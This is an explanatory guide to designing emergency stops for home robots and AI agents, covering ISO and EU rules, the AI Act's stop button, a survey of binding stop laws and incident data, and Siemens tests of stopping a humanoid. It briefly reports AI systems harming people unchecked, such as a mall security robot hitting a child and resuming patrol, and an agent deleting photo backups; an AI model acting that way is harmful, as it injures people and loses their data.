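# Designing emergency stops that ordinary people can use on consumer robots and AI agents

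## What an emergency stop is and what changes in a home

An emergency stop is a function that lets a person halt a dangerous machine with a single action. On factory equipment, the control is usually a red, mushroom-shaped button on a yellow background. Escalators and petrol stations have emergency stops too. Engineers spent several decades working out how these buttons should behave, mostly for workplaces, where an employer decides who comes near the machine and what training they get first.

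Companies now sell robots and AI agents to people who use them without an employer's support. The robots clean floors, mow lawns or walk around a flat on two legs. An AI agent is software in which an AI model takes actions through tools and accounts, such as deleting email or making purchases. Either can do damage quickly, and the person best placed to stop it may be a grandparent, a babysitter or a six-year-old.

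### Stopping, pausing and switching off

Most engineers use the definition from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015) defines an emergency stop as a function, triggered by a single human action, that is meant to avert or reduce a hazard to people, or damage to the machine or to work in progress. It must be available at all times and override whatever else the machine is doing, without interfering with other protections such as the release of a trapped person. Because the definition includes damage to work in progress, it is also useful for AI agents, which are more likely to harm data, money or somebody's reputation than to injure anyone.

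An ordinary off switch does less than an emergency stop. The European Union treats it as a "normal stop" in its Machinery Regulation, meaning that it brings the machine safely to a complete halt and then cuts power to the motors. An emergency stop control must also be clearly visible and quick to reach, and it must end the dangerous process as fast as possible without creating new risks. The off switch leaves the machine ready to restart as soon as someone presses start, which an emergency stop must not do.

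A pause is weaker still. It is closest to what the regulation calls an "operational stop", which leaves the motors under power, so the machine has to monitor and maintain the standstill. The pause button in a robot vacuum's app typically just suspends the job until somebody resumes it.

A sensor or safety function triggers a protective stop without waiting for a person. The OPC Foundation, an industry body that publishes data standards for machines, repeats ISO's older wording for robots, in which motion stops for safeguarding purposes and the program keeps its place so that it can restart easily. A domestic example is a robot mower that stops its blades when someone lifts it.

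The sensor maker Leuze distinguishes an emergency stop from "emergency off", which cuts the electricity. An emergency stop may leave voltage on the drive, provided the movement has safely ended. After an emergency off, the movement may continue. For example, a vertical axis without a brake drops under its own weight, so telling people to pull the plug is sometimes bad advice.

### Stop categories, latching and the safe state

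Engineers sort stops into categories by what happens to the power.

- **Category 0** cuts power at once, and the machine coasts to rest. Pulling the plug on a running blender does this.
- **Category 1** brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts power, like a treadmill that slows its belt gradually before the motor switches off.
- **Category 2** brings the machine to a controlled halt and keeps the power on. A self-balancing scooter standing still under its rider is in this condition, and the rider would fall if the motors went dead.

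ISO allows only categories 0 and 1 for emergency stops, and designers choose between them by assessing the risk. That works for a machine that is harmless without power, but a robot balancing on two legs can fall and cause harm when it loses power.

Latching means that the machine stays stopped until a person deliberately resets it. A mushroom button latches mechanically, staying down until someone twists or pulls it. While it is down, no start command may have any effect. The reset permits a restart but must not itself start the machine, so restarting always takes two decisions. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe an example in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*. Their team at Siemens put a Unitree G1 humanoid to work in a cell of about 3 by 1.5 metres, with a light curtain (a row of beams that detects anyone crossing it) on the open side. After any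 stop, the safety logic latched, and the robot could not move until the operator had cleared the beams or released the button, and then acknowledged the stop on a control panel.

A machine should stay stopped until someone deliberately resets it, because the person who pressed the button may still have a hand in it, and someone else who cannot see why it stopped may want it running. That other person could be a colleague in a factory or a child with the app open at home. An AI agent should likewise stay without its permissions after an emergency stop until the owner restores them, and neither a scheduled task nor a restart of the app should reactivate it.

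The safe state is the condition a machine must reach and hold after a stop so that it no longer endangers anyone. For a blender, that means still blades. But a robot that is pressing someone against a wall would still endanger them if it stopped moving, so the European Union requires that an emergency stop trigger certain safeguard movements, or permit someone to trigger them, where necessary. Its rules on control systems also forbid a machine to drop or throw what it is holding, which constrains how a robot carrying a kettle can stop.

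Another ISO requirement depends on the safe state: a person deciding whether to press the button should not have to consider what will happen next. A factory designer can usually meet this requirement because they know what the machine will be holding and where people will stand. This is much harder in a home, where a person who suspects that the robot might fall onto the dog has good reason to hesitate.

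### Why the emergency stop is a backup

Safety engineers work through risks in a fixed order. In ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft revision of the general standard ISO 12100, the designer first tries to remove or reduce the hazard by changing the machine itself, for instance with weaker motors or softer surfaces. The designer then adds guards and protective devices to deal with what remains, and finally warnings and instructions. ISO classes the emergency stop as a complementary measure outside this sequence, to be used alongside the other measures and never in place of them.

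ISO (1996) already described the emergency stop as a backup measure, for example in case of failure, and the European Union's current regulation uses the same word. Leuze explains that it is a backup because a person has to trigger it. That person has to be present, notice the danger, decide to act and reach the control. The stopping time then runs from the person's action until the dangerous motion or activity has ceased. A robot arm moving at one metre per second travels a metre for every second the person hesitates, while a soft arm with a weak motor protects people even when nobody is watching. As is usual, Ding and colleagues relied mainly on the light curtain and the layout of the workspace to protect people in their cell, with the emergency stop as a supplement.

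For the reasons just given, a stop button can't replace the light curtains and fences that a home lacks. If the safety case for a home robot depends mainly on the button, the designer should make the robot lighter, slower or softer.

Some products need no emergency stop. The European Union's regulation exempts machines on which one would not reduce the risk, for example because it would not shorten the stopping time. A robot vacuum plausibly qualifies, because it is light and slow and its ordinary button stops it about as fast as an emergency stop could. The same argument does not extend to a robot mower, which has blades. The regulation may not apply to a given home robot at all, because it excludes many household appliances.

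### What factories take for granted

The most basic assumption behind the rules described so far is that everyone near the machine is a trained adult. ISO's *Robotics*, the 2025 safety standard for industrial robots, covers workplaces that keep the public out and admit only working adults, and it excludes consumer products. Under British law, only people with adequate information, instruction and training may use work equipment, according to HSE's *Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998 (PUWER)*, a summary by the country's workplace safety regulator.

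The ISO draft groups the other people a machine might endanger by how much they understand. Operators of neighbouring machines are likely to know the specific hazards. Office staff know little about the hazards but know the site's safety procedures. Visitors and members of the public, including children, are likely to know very little about either. People in this last group visit a factory floor only occasionally and with an escort, but in a home they live with the machine. A toddler cannot read a label, and a guest has never seen the instructions. An older person may understand the robot but be unable to cross the room in time or hear the alarm.

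Factories also mark off the work area. The basic principle in HSE's *Safe interventions* is to keep people away from dangerous moving parts until the equipment is in a safe condition, using means such as fences and interlocked gates. This is easier because industrial robots tend to stay in one place. ANSI, the American standards institute, describes them as large, heavy and fixed in position. People buy home robots to work in the same space they live in, and pets share that space. The ISO draft does not cover harm to domestic animals, though a note in it says the same assessment method would work for them.

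Another assumption is that the designer knows the hazards. Under the ISO draft, the designer lists the tasks people will perform with the machine in every phase of its life, along with readily predictable misuse, and works out what could go wrong in each. This is feasible for a robot that stacks boxes but much less so for a humanoid that takes spoken requests, where the hazard may be the soup someone has just asked it to carry. For an AI agent, the hazards change whenever the owner connects another account.

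A factory worker can also expect to find a control within reach. In Britain, *The Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998* (1998) require employers to provide "readily accessible" emergency stop controls where appropriate. On a fixed machine, this means putting buttons in the right places. With a robot that moves around, every position has a drawback. A person who is afraid of the robot has to approach it to press a button on its body. A button on the wall helps only in that room. A button in an app helps only someone who has the phone, unlocked and signed in to the right account, so a babysitter couldn't use it.

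Finally, an industrial robot has somebody in charge of it. The OPC Foundation, quoting ISO's robot vocabulary, defines an operator as the person designated to start, monitor and stop the robot. Households don't designate anyone, and people start the robot vacuum from the office or leave an AI agent working overnight.

Real factories don't always meet these assumptions either. HSE notes that many injuries happen when operators step in to clear a blockage or make an adjustment, often without much planning. Some homes, such as that of an adult who lives alone and has read the manual, meet several of the assumptions. But a manufacturer cannot choose its customers' households, so a consumer product has to be safe in homes that meet none of them.

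### What is on sale in late 2026

Robot vacuums and robot mowers are established consumer goods, but humanoids for the home are only just arriving. The best known is NEO, from 1X. In *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, Merritt (2025) reported preorders at $20,000, or $499 a month with a six-month commitment. NEO is 5 feet 6 inches tall and has a soft body. It moves slowly and sometimes falls over, carries about 55 pounds and runs for four hours on a charge.

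The price had not changed by July 2026, when Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, gave the same figures and expected the robot in American homes at the end of the year. By late October NEO was on sale, but a human operator in a virtual-reality headset controlled it, according to the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026). This arrangement complicates the question of who is in charge. Like the factory operator, the remote operator is trained and designated, but sees the room only through the robot's cameras. The person in danger is in the room and isn't controlling the robot, so a stop has to override the remote operator as well as the AI.

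The Chinese company Unitree sells smaller humanoids for much less. Xinhua's *Unitree makes humanoid robots more affordable* (2026) put the new starting price of its R1 at 29,900 yuan (about $4,300 at the article's exchange rate), down from 39,900 yuan ($5,800), with immediate delivery. That price buys the R1 Air, while the standard R1 still costs 39,900 yuan, according to 王's *宇树R1人形机器人开放现货销售，起售价2.99万元* (2026), which cites Unitree's website. The robot stands 1.23 metres tall and weighs about 27 kilograms. Its intended buyers are developers and schools, according to 每日经济新闻's *宇树宣布大降价，开放现货销售！* (2026), but at that price some will surely end up in homes.

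Larger machines are coming. *Media Monitor* (2026), relaying the newsletter The Rundown Robotics, listed Unitree's H2 at $29,900. It is 1.8 metres tall and weighs 70 kilograms, so a fall would be far more serious than with the R1. The New York startup Tuesday Labs is taking $200 deposits on Voxel, a two-legged home robot projected to cost $20,000, for delivery in 2028 or later.

AI agents that act through a user's accounts are also on sale, often by subscription. They cost far less than a humanoid robot and need no delivery, so many households will have to stop an agent before they ever have to stop a robot.

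### Three questions for any stop

A designer or assessor can put the same three questions to all of these products.

**Can the person trigger the stop in time?** That person is whoever is present when something goes wrong, who may not be the buyer. With an AI agent, there may be nobody watching.

An emergency stop should work even when the AI does not. A spoken "stop" is no use if the misbehaving model has to process it, and a button in an app fails in much the same way if the robot's main computer has frozen.

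Stopping a robot or an agent partway through a task may not be safe. The robot may be halfway down the stairs with a child behind it when someone presses the button, and an agent may have deleted the old copies of a family's photographs before it finished saving the new copies.

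## Which standards and laws apply

Technical standards are voluntary unless a law or a customer requires them. The European Union lists "harmonised" standards in its Official Journal, and a product that follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirements that standard covers. Factory robots have a detailed standard of this kind. Coverage of home robots is patchy, and hardly any binding rules on stopping apply to AI agents that work through their owners' accounts.

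### The general standard for emergency stops

Designers usually start from ISO 13850, the source of the emergency stop definition in the previous section. It applies to nearly every machine, whatever type of energy it uses. The current edition dates from 2015, but ISO opened a periodic review in October 2025, so anyone starting a product now should check for a newer edition.

Its core is already familiar: a single human action, priority over all other functions, latching, and a reset that does not start the machine. It also sets the colours. The part a person presses must be red and, as far as practicable, any background behind it yellow. Some of its less famous requirements matter a good deal in a home:

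- Once someone has pressed the button, the dangerous movement must end without any further intervention. An app that responds to a press with "Are you sure?" fails this, and fails the single-action rule too.
- Each button should stop the whole machine. A designer may limit a button to one section, for example where stopping everything would create new hazards, but people must then be able to identify at the button what it covers. A household with two robots and one remote control has the same problem.
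- The stop must leave other safety functions working. A magnetic clamp or a brake may therefore need power after everything else has lost it.
- The instructions must tell people to inspect the machine before they reset it.

ISO 13850 makes an exception for hand-held and hand-operated machines, such as a drill, whose user already has a finger on the trigger. It makes another for machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. EU law has a matching exemption, which the manufacturer of a robot vacuum could plausibly use. A manufacturer relying on the second ISO exception should be able to show with measurements that an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, for example by comparing the stopping time with the ordinary button and with a dedicated emergency stop.

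ISO classifies its machinery standards by how specific they are. ISO 13850 is a generic "type-B" standard, and a "type-C" standard for a particular kind of machine takes precedence wherever the two differ. A designer who starts from ISO 13850 therefore also needs to look for a standard on the product itself.

### What ISO 10218 adds for industrial robots

ISO 10218 is the type-C standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the application, meaning the robot with its tools, workpieces and surrounding cell. The 2025 revision made both parts much more explicit. According to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, Part 1 now requires more than 20 safety functions, up from a few in the 2011 edition.

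The old edition required performance level d for nearly all safety-related control functions. (Performance levels grade a safety function's reliability from a to e, with e the most reliable.) The new one sets a default for each function. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by a member of ISO's robotics committee, lists some of the defaults in Part 2. An emergency stop is mandatory, with a default of level c. A protective stop and a reduced-speed function that holds the robot to 250 millimetres per second or less are also mandatory, with a default of level d. A designer may depart from these defaults after a more thorough risk assessment, which means more paperwork.

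The emergency stop probably has a lower default because it backs up devices such as light curtains. That reasoning does not apply to a home robot without such devices, so level d is a sensible target for its button as well.

Very weak robots face less strict requirements. Class I covers robots whose moving arm has a mass of at most 10 kilograms, with a force of up to 50 newtons (roughly the weight of a five-kilogram bag) and a speed of up to 250 millimetres per second. These figures come from *Revision of EN ISO 10218, Safety requirements for industrial robots*, an account of the final draft by KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation. According to IBF Solutions, the control functions of Class I robots usually need only level b. The same approach would suit home products, since a weaker robot depends less on its electronics for safety.

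The revision also requires a normal stop, for instance for the end of a shift, as a safety function in its own right. One aim is to keep people from using the emergency stop for routine stops. A home robot needs an easy normal stop for the same reason.

For designers of consumer robots, the strictest rule concerns portable controls. Under the draft that KAN describes, any portable control that can start motion, including a smartphone or tablet, must have an emergency stop and a three-position enabling button. Devices that only monitor the robot are exempt. The robot stops if the person lets go of the enabling button or squeezes it all the way in, as a frightened person might. An ordinary phone has no such button, so a typical robot vacuum app, which can start the machine remotely, would fail. Only one control station may be active at a time, which matters for a home robot that both a remote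 operator and the people in the room can control.

According to Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table*, pressing the emergency stop button on a factory arm's handheld control triggers a category 1 stop, which cuts power to the arm only once all its joints are at a monitored standstill. The manufacturer warns customers not to use this function for safeguarding.

None of these requirements formally applies at home. Part 1 excludes consumer products, and Part 2 excludes situations where the public or non-working adults have access (ISO, 2025). A manufacturer can, and often should, borrow the requirements for a home robot, but it cannot claim that ISO 10218 covers the product.

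### Standards for homes and gardens

The standards written for consumer and service robots divide the field by type of machine.

- **ISO 13482** is the closest match for a robot that helps around the house. Its 2014 edition covers personal care robots, including mobile servant robots, devices that physically assist the body, and machines that carry a person. ISO has been revising it to cover service robots more broadly, so an assessor should confirm which edition is in force.
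- **IEC 60335-2-107** covers battery-powered robotic lawnmowers, within a large series on household appliances. It deals with a manual stop on the mower as well as with sensors that respond to lifting.
- **UL 3300** is a North American standard for service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots.
- **ISO 25785-1** is a project on industrial mobile robots that must balance actively, such as two-legged ones.

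Robot mowers are the easiest to write a standard for because they do one job and their main hazard, the blades, is well known. A standard can therefore specify fairly precisely what must stop. Two-legged home robots are the hardest. ISO 25785-1 addresses their balance problem but is for industrial robots, while ISO 13482 addresses home use but predates the current humanoids by a decade. Until one standard covers both balance and home use, manufacturers have to combine the two and justify the result with their own risk assessments.

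### The EU Machinery Regulation

Regulation 2023/1230 is due to replace the EU's Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. The regulation's main stop requirements, described in the previous section, bind anyone who places a covered machine on the European market, but it can be hard to tell whether a home product is covered.

The regulation excludes household appliances intended for domestic use if the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment already cover them, so a Wi-Fi robot vacuum is excluded. The European Commission's guide to the outgoing directive treats electric garden machinery as machinery even when a household owns it, so a robotic mower is covered. A home humanoid could be classified either way, because it does an appliance's work but can be as heavy as a person and able to lift a suitcase. Its manufacturer would be wise to meet the regulation's stop requirements, because the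 robot poses the hazards they address however it is classified.

Following ISO 10218 will not be enough to meet the incoming EU law. According to IBF Solutions, the EU harmonised the new edition on 7 September 2026, but under the old directive, which expires within weeks. KAN reported that the final drafts met some of the incoming law's additional requirements and not others. The gaps included requirements for self-developing AI in safety functions and some requirements for autonomous mobile machinery. Self-developing AI and autonomous movement are the features that distinguish home robots from a fixed factory arm.

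### The AI Act's "stop button"

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act is the only provision in these laws that explicitly mentions a stop button for AI. It requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system can interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure, so that it comes "to a halt in a safe state". According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), the provider, usually the manufacturer, must supply a system that can be interrupted, assess the oversight measures in its technical documentation, and describe them in the instructions. A recital adds that the system should have built-in constraints that it cannot override. But the act does not define a safe state or explain how a system reaches one, so designers have to take both from machinery practice.

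The duty does not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the law firm Cooley reports, and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The new dates, from Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, are:

- **2 December 2027** for stand-alone systems in listed fields, such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services.
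- **2 August 2028** for AI embedded in products that other EU safety laws regulate.

Freshfields, another law firm, lists medical devices, machinery and toys among the products with the later date. It says the date was delayed partly because the technical standards that manufacturers need to show compliance would not have been ready in time.

**Which home robots does it reach?** Under the act as adopted in 2024, AI in a product is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the listed safety laws, or be that product itself, and the law must require an outside body to assess the product. The vision system that keeps a humanoid from walking into a toddler might meet both conditions, but software that plans a vacuum's cleaning route would not. The Omnibus complicates this for robots that count as machinery, which SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital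 Omnibus AI* treats as a special case. Manufacturers should therefore check whether the AI Act's stop duty applies to their robot directly or whether the machinery rules take its place.

Whether an agent must have a stop button depends on what it is used for. The duty will apply from December 2027 to an agent that an employer uses to screen job applicants. It won't apply when the same agent sorts its owner's email and orders groceries, because those tasks fall outside the listed fields. Most tasks that consumers currently give agents also fall outside them, including the deletions and purchases that people are most likely to want to stop.

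Even where the duty covers a product used at home, it is poorly suited to households. Under the act, a "deployer", typically a business, must assign oversight to someone with the necessary competence, training and authority. The definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. So the manufacturer must provide the stop, but nobody in the household has a duty to learn how it works or to be there when it is needed.

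The act's other powers are too slow to help someone whose robot is misbehaving. Perez describes a chain of notifications among companies and authorities, with deadlines of two to fifteen days for reporting serious incidents. No one in the chain has to confirm that the system has stopped. The European Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Withdrawal would remove the model from the market, but the owner would still need a control they can press.

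### Forty instruments, seven binding stops

Other jurisdictions offer even less. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, surveyed forty AI governance instruments: laws from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and international principles, technical standards and corporate policies. He counted a stop requirement as binding if it let an authority order a halt, obliged a company to carry one out, or required the system to include a way to halt it. Only seven qualified. They are the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two South Korean framework acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence.

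The proportion depends on how one counts. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, which all address much the same problem and contain no binding stop requirement. Counting them as one would give seven out of 28. Perez also left out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes, and the Machinery Regulation is not on his list. A home robot may therefore be subject to a binding stop requirement that his count misses, but no such second source of law covers AI agents.

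Only three of the seven are aimed at a system in operation: the AI Act, Vietnam's law and the older of the two South Korean acts. In Vietnam, developers and providers must respond to a serious incident by fixing, suspending or recalling the system, and state agencies can also require a suspension. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. The other four mostly act on a service or its use. California's law, for example, requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has disabled the labelling of AI-generated content, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

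These laws mostly give companies and officials the power to stop these systems. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would do the same. It would require large developers to be able to shut their systems down and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do it, but it would not give householders a stop button.

Perez found no instrument that specifies the order for stopping the parts of a system or fully explains what to preserve and when operation may resume. A designer of consumer agents has to rely on voluntary documents, which also give little detail. The US standards institute NIST asks for working mechanisms to override or deactivate an AI system. In its 2022 internal standard, Microsoft asks developers to describe how they would roll a system back or turn features off, and how long each would take to reach every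 endpoint. The time to reach every endpoint is close to a stopping time for software, and every agent provider ought to publish such a figure.

### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez also examined real incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. He took 1,480 incidents from 2003 to 2026, used 80 to develop his coding scheme, and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, code the remaining 1,400. Neither model had access to the other's answers. Each incident was coded for whether AI was central to the harm, what (if anything) stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible. A stop had to interrupt the system, so withdrawing a product after the harm was complete did not count.

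After removing incidents in which AI was incidental, Perez had 1,213 left. Nothing stopped the system in 972 of them, about 80%. Companies, regulators, courts and infrastructure providers stopped it in 209 of the other 241. The remaining 32 stops were technical cut-offs inside the system, the closest thing in the data to an emergency stop.

He then sorted the 972 unstopped cases by what had gone wrong. In 340, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but did not exist. Of these, 506 lacked the legal authority for one and 126 lacked the technology.

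That headline does not hold for the products discussed here. Technology was what was missing in 51 of 64 cases of physical harm, and in 30 of 35 cases involving systems acting with little supervision. In 2016, for example, a security robot in a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. Nothing interrupted it at the time, though the mall withdrew its robots within days.

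Perez's figures also imply that unused stops were a more common failure than missing ones, though he does not say so. His data contain 120 incidents with these more autonomous systems, of which about 38 ended in a stop. If no stop existed in 35 of the remaining 82, then in about 47 somebody could have stopped the system, with a switch or a legal power, but did not. Adding a button therefore addresses only the smaller part of the problem.

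The two language models that classified the cases gave the same answer in 91% of cases on whether AI was central, 80% on what stopped the system and 60% on whether a stop was feasible. On a measure that corrects for chance agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, they scored 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32. Perez points out that the measure is harsh when most cases fall into one category, as they do here, but 0.32 is still weak, and the split between unused and missing stops depends on the feasibility judgement. He resolved disagreements by fixed rules and decided the cases involving autonomous systems or physical harm himself. He also rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed and changed five, so two models can evidently make the same mistake.

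Some of the results also depend on his definitions. He classed harms from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as legal gaps by convention, which raises the legal share. He fixed the coding scheme before the models began, but didn't deposit it with an outside registry until both had finished coding. The deposit was under embargo, and he made it before resolving the models' disagreements.

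The database is also limited because it records only failures that somebody reported. If a parent switches off a robot just before it knocks over a pan, nobody files a report, so the 80% figure is weak evidence of how often stops work in general. The sample of robots and software agents is also small. The 30 technical gaps among autonomous systems involved 15 vehicles, eight robots and only six software agents. The finding that stops often go unused deserves attention because it concerns a basic design choice, but it needs support from experiments with users.

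### Four products compared

The first row of this table follows ISO 13850 and ISO 10218. The other rows are design recommendations that adapt those rules for untrained people, since no law or standard settles all of these points for consumer products.

| Product | Who must be able to stop it | By what control | How reliably | How it restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory robot | Operators and others working at the cell | Red latching button, including on any portable control that can start motion | Level c by default; level d for protective stops | Manual reset, then a separate start command |
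| Home robot | Anyone in the room, including guests and children | Latching control that needs no phone, account or password | Level c at least; level d if no sensor reliably protects people | Reset at the robot after checking around it, then a separate start |
| Robotic mower | Anyone in the garden | Stop button on the mower, plus a protective stop when someone lifts it | Level c for the button and level d for the lift sensor | At the mower, with the owner's code; never on a schedule |
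| AI agent | The owner and a second person the owner chooses | Control outside the agent that withdraws its permissions | No equivalent grade; must work when the model does not respond | The owner restores permissions; reopening the app does not |

In a factory, roughly the same trained people can stop a machine and restart it. At home, these should be different groups. A six-year-old should be able to stop the mower but not restart its blades, and a babysitter who stops the robot should not have to decide whether it is fit to resume. Fewer people should be able to stop an agent, because a control that anyone could use would also let a stranger cut off someone's payments or messages, so the agent's row names a second person rather than everybody.

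## Deciding what the robot should do when it is stopped

The standards and laws covered so far specify how an emergency stop should work, but they mostly leave the designer to choose the safe state. That choice comes early in the design because it determines what brakes the robot needs, how its gripper works and whether it should have legs.

### Two questions for every hazard

For each hazard in the risk assessment, the designer first notes what the robot is doing, what it is holding and who might be nearby. In most cases, the designer can then decide what the robot should do when stopped by asking whether cutting the power would remove the hazard and whether it would create another.

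- If cutting power removes the hazard quickly and creates no new one, category 0 (an immediate power cut) is best, because it depends on the fewest working parts.
- If the hazard persists for a while after the power goes, the machine needs a brake.
- If cutting power creates a new hazard, such as a falling load, the machine should first come to a controlled halt and then lose power, which is category 1.
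- If the machine is dangerous whenever it lacks power, the designer should look for a mechanical substitute, such as a gripper that stays shut by itself or a posture the robot can hold with its motors dead.

Machines that are dangerous without power deserve the most effort, because a flat battery or a blown fuse can make them dangerous when nobody has pressed the stop button.

Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that industrial teams must define approved exit states for autonomous robots. A home robot that does many jobs may need several such states, but the person pressing the button should not have to choose between them. The robot should select one based on a few things it can sense directly, such as whether its gripper is holding something.

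### A vacuum, a mower and two arms

The emergency stop on **a robot vacuum** can simply cut the power, because the vacuum stops within centimetres and can't fall unless it is at the top of the stairs. The remaining hazard is a cord, hair or a pet's tail wound round the brush, so the brush should turn freely by hand once the motor is off.

A mower blade keeps spinning after its motor loses power. A blade turning 3,000 times a minute that takes three seconds to stop makes about 75 more turns. Engineers usually fit a brake that a spring applies and electricity holds off, so that losing power stops the blade. This is still a category 0 stop, and it works with a flat battery. The wheels need the same kind of brake if the mower could roll down a slope.

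**An arm holding a pan of hot soup** is harder to stop safely. Without brakes, the arm sags when its motors lose power, and a gripper that needs power to stay shut drops the pan. But brakes that close abruptly can spill the soup, because its surface tilts as the arm slows, by an angle whose tangent is the deceleration divided by gravitational acceleration. An arm moving at one metre per second that slows evenly to a stop in 0.1 seconds travels only 5 centimetres, but the surface tilts by about 45 degrees. Stopping in 0.5 seconds reduces the tilt to about 12 degrees but increases the distance to 25 centimetres, which could be enough to reach a child's face.

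Carrying the pan at a quarter of the speed avoids most of this trade-off. A 0.1-second stop then takes about 1 centimetre and tilts the liquid's surface by 14 degrees. The robot should make a category 1 stop, keeping the pan level as the arm slows down, then closing the brakes and turning off the power. The gripper should hold the pan without power but let an adult take it out by hand. If the pan is over a lit hob, the designer also has to decide what turns off the hob, because stopping the robot will not.

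**When an arm is pressing on a person**, the stop should trigger one of the safeguard movements that EU law provides for. Braking would keep up the pressure, and an arm without brakes may settle its weight on the person. The arm should stop pushing at once, back off a few centimetres along the path it came by, then brake and lose power. It should move slowly and with little force, because it may have hooked round the person or somebody else may be standing behind it.

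A humanoid's arms and legs may need to stop in different ways. An interviewee in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker* describes a robot that recognises a nearby person and powers off parts of itself. The arms could go limp while the legs keep the robot upright, as long as the sudden shift in weight does not upset its balance.

### Freeing a trapped person

Backing off may fail, so the designer also has to plan how a trapped person gets free after the stop. Latching makes this harder, because driving the arm away normally requires a reset, and nobody should reset the robot while a person is still caught in it.

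The most dependable release for a stopped robot arm works by hand, with no power, phone or tools. A weak arm can have joints that move when a person pushes on them with the motors off. A stronger arm with brakes needs a clearly marked lever on the arm itself. Releasing a brake can drop the arm onto a person underneath, so each lever should free one joint at a time, or a spring should carry the arm's weight.

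A powered release can supplement this. It should use a hold-to-run control, which permits motion only while someone keeps it pressed, and should move the arm slowly and only away from the person. It will not help when the battery is flat or the computer has crashed.

The trapped person may have to free themselves with one hand, so the release has to be within reach from either side of the arm. Designers of heavy humanoids should also plan for the robot falling on someone. Few people can lift 70 kilograms, the weight of Unitree's H2, but an adult might be able to roll a limp robot aside if it has handholds. The robot must not try to stand up during the rescue.

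### Why a walking robot has no simple off state

A humanoid falls when its motors lose power. In a talk reported by Tech Briefs (2025), Melonee Wise, then chief product officer of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, said the industry lacked even "that easy big red button e-stop capability". She said the methods used for wheeled warehouse robots do not carry over because a humanoid needs active control to stay upright and has to touch things to do its job, whereas wheeled robots stay safe mainly by touching nothing. She also said that no humanoid was yet "cooperatively safe", meaning able to share a space with people without working on the same object.

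Wise had a commercial interest, since Agility sells its robots partly on safety, but the company's history supports her view. According to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, an earlier version of its robot Digit depended on an external safety controller and fell when it lost communication with that controller. The company then put a safety controller on the robot and added a category 1 stop, but still kept its deployed robots behind barriers.

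Falls worry experienced roboticists too. Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the vacuum maker iRobot, was "way too close" to a Digit when it fell some years ago and has not approached a walking one since, according to Briefly's *Why iRobot's founder won't go within 10 feet of today's walking robots*.

The planned standard ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill the gap. Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, an American trade group, helps lead the US delegation working on it, alongside engineers from Boston Dynamics and Agility. The Information reported a rift among roboticists over how strict the rules should be. FutureParty's *Humanoid Robots Get Kill Switches* describes one camp that puts safety first and another that fears heavy rules will stifle innovation.

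### The Siemens study

Ding and colleagues at Siemens describe a "fail-passive gap" between conventional safety engineering and walking robots. Conventional safety engineering assumes that a machine is safe once it has no power, but a walking robot's safe state is a balanced stand, which lasts only while its own software keeps working.

In a test cell, the Unitree G1 walked between two workstations along a conveyor, picking up and dropping a one-inch cube. A light curtain and an emergency stop button fed a certified safety controller, which sent stop commands to the robot by radio. A second controller, running on the G1's ordinary onboard computer, then signaled the walking software to bring the robot to a balanced halt. A comparable Siemens design for factory machines uses two heavy-duty switches to cut the power at this stage, but the G1 had no equivalent switches.

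Ding and colleagues added up the delays from the moment somebody crosses the light curtain:

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Light curtain detects the person | 11 ms |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4–10 ms |
| Safety controller processes it | 15–40 ms |
| Radio carries the command to the robot | 30–39 ms |
| Robot's computer receives and handles it | 5–20 ms |
| Robot comes to a standstill | 300–1,000 ms |

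The longest times add up to about 1.1 seconds when the radio is working normally, and nearly all of that is the robot's own movement. If the radio fails, a watchdog timer waits up to 192 milliseconds before halting the robot, which raises the total to about 1.3 seconds. Faster electronics would hardly help, so a designer who wants a shorter stopping time has to change how the robot walks, or how fast.

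They also cut communication while the robot was moving. They switched off the radio access point, disconnected an antenna, unplugged a network cable and halted the safety controller, three times each. In all twelve trials the robot came to a balanced stand in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. With no falls in twelve trials, the true rate of falling could still be as high as 22% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). The robot's balancing software was also working in every trial, so the results apply to a lost connection and are little guide to what would happen if that software crashed.

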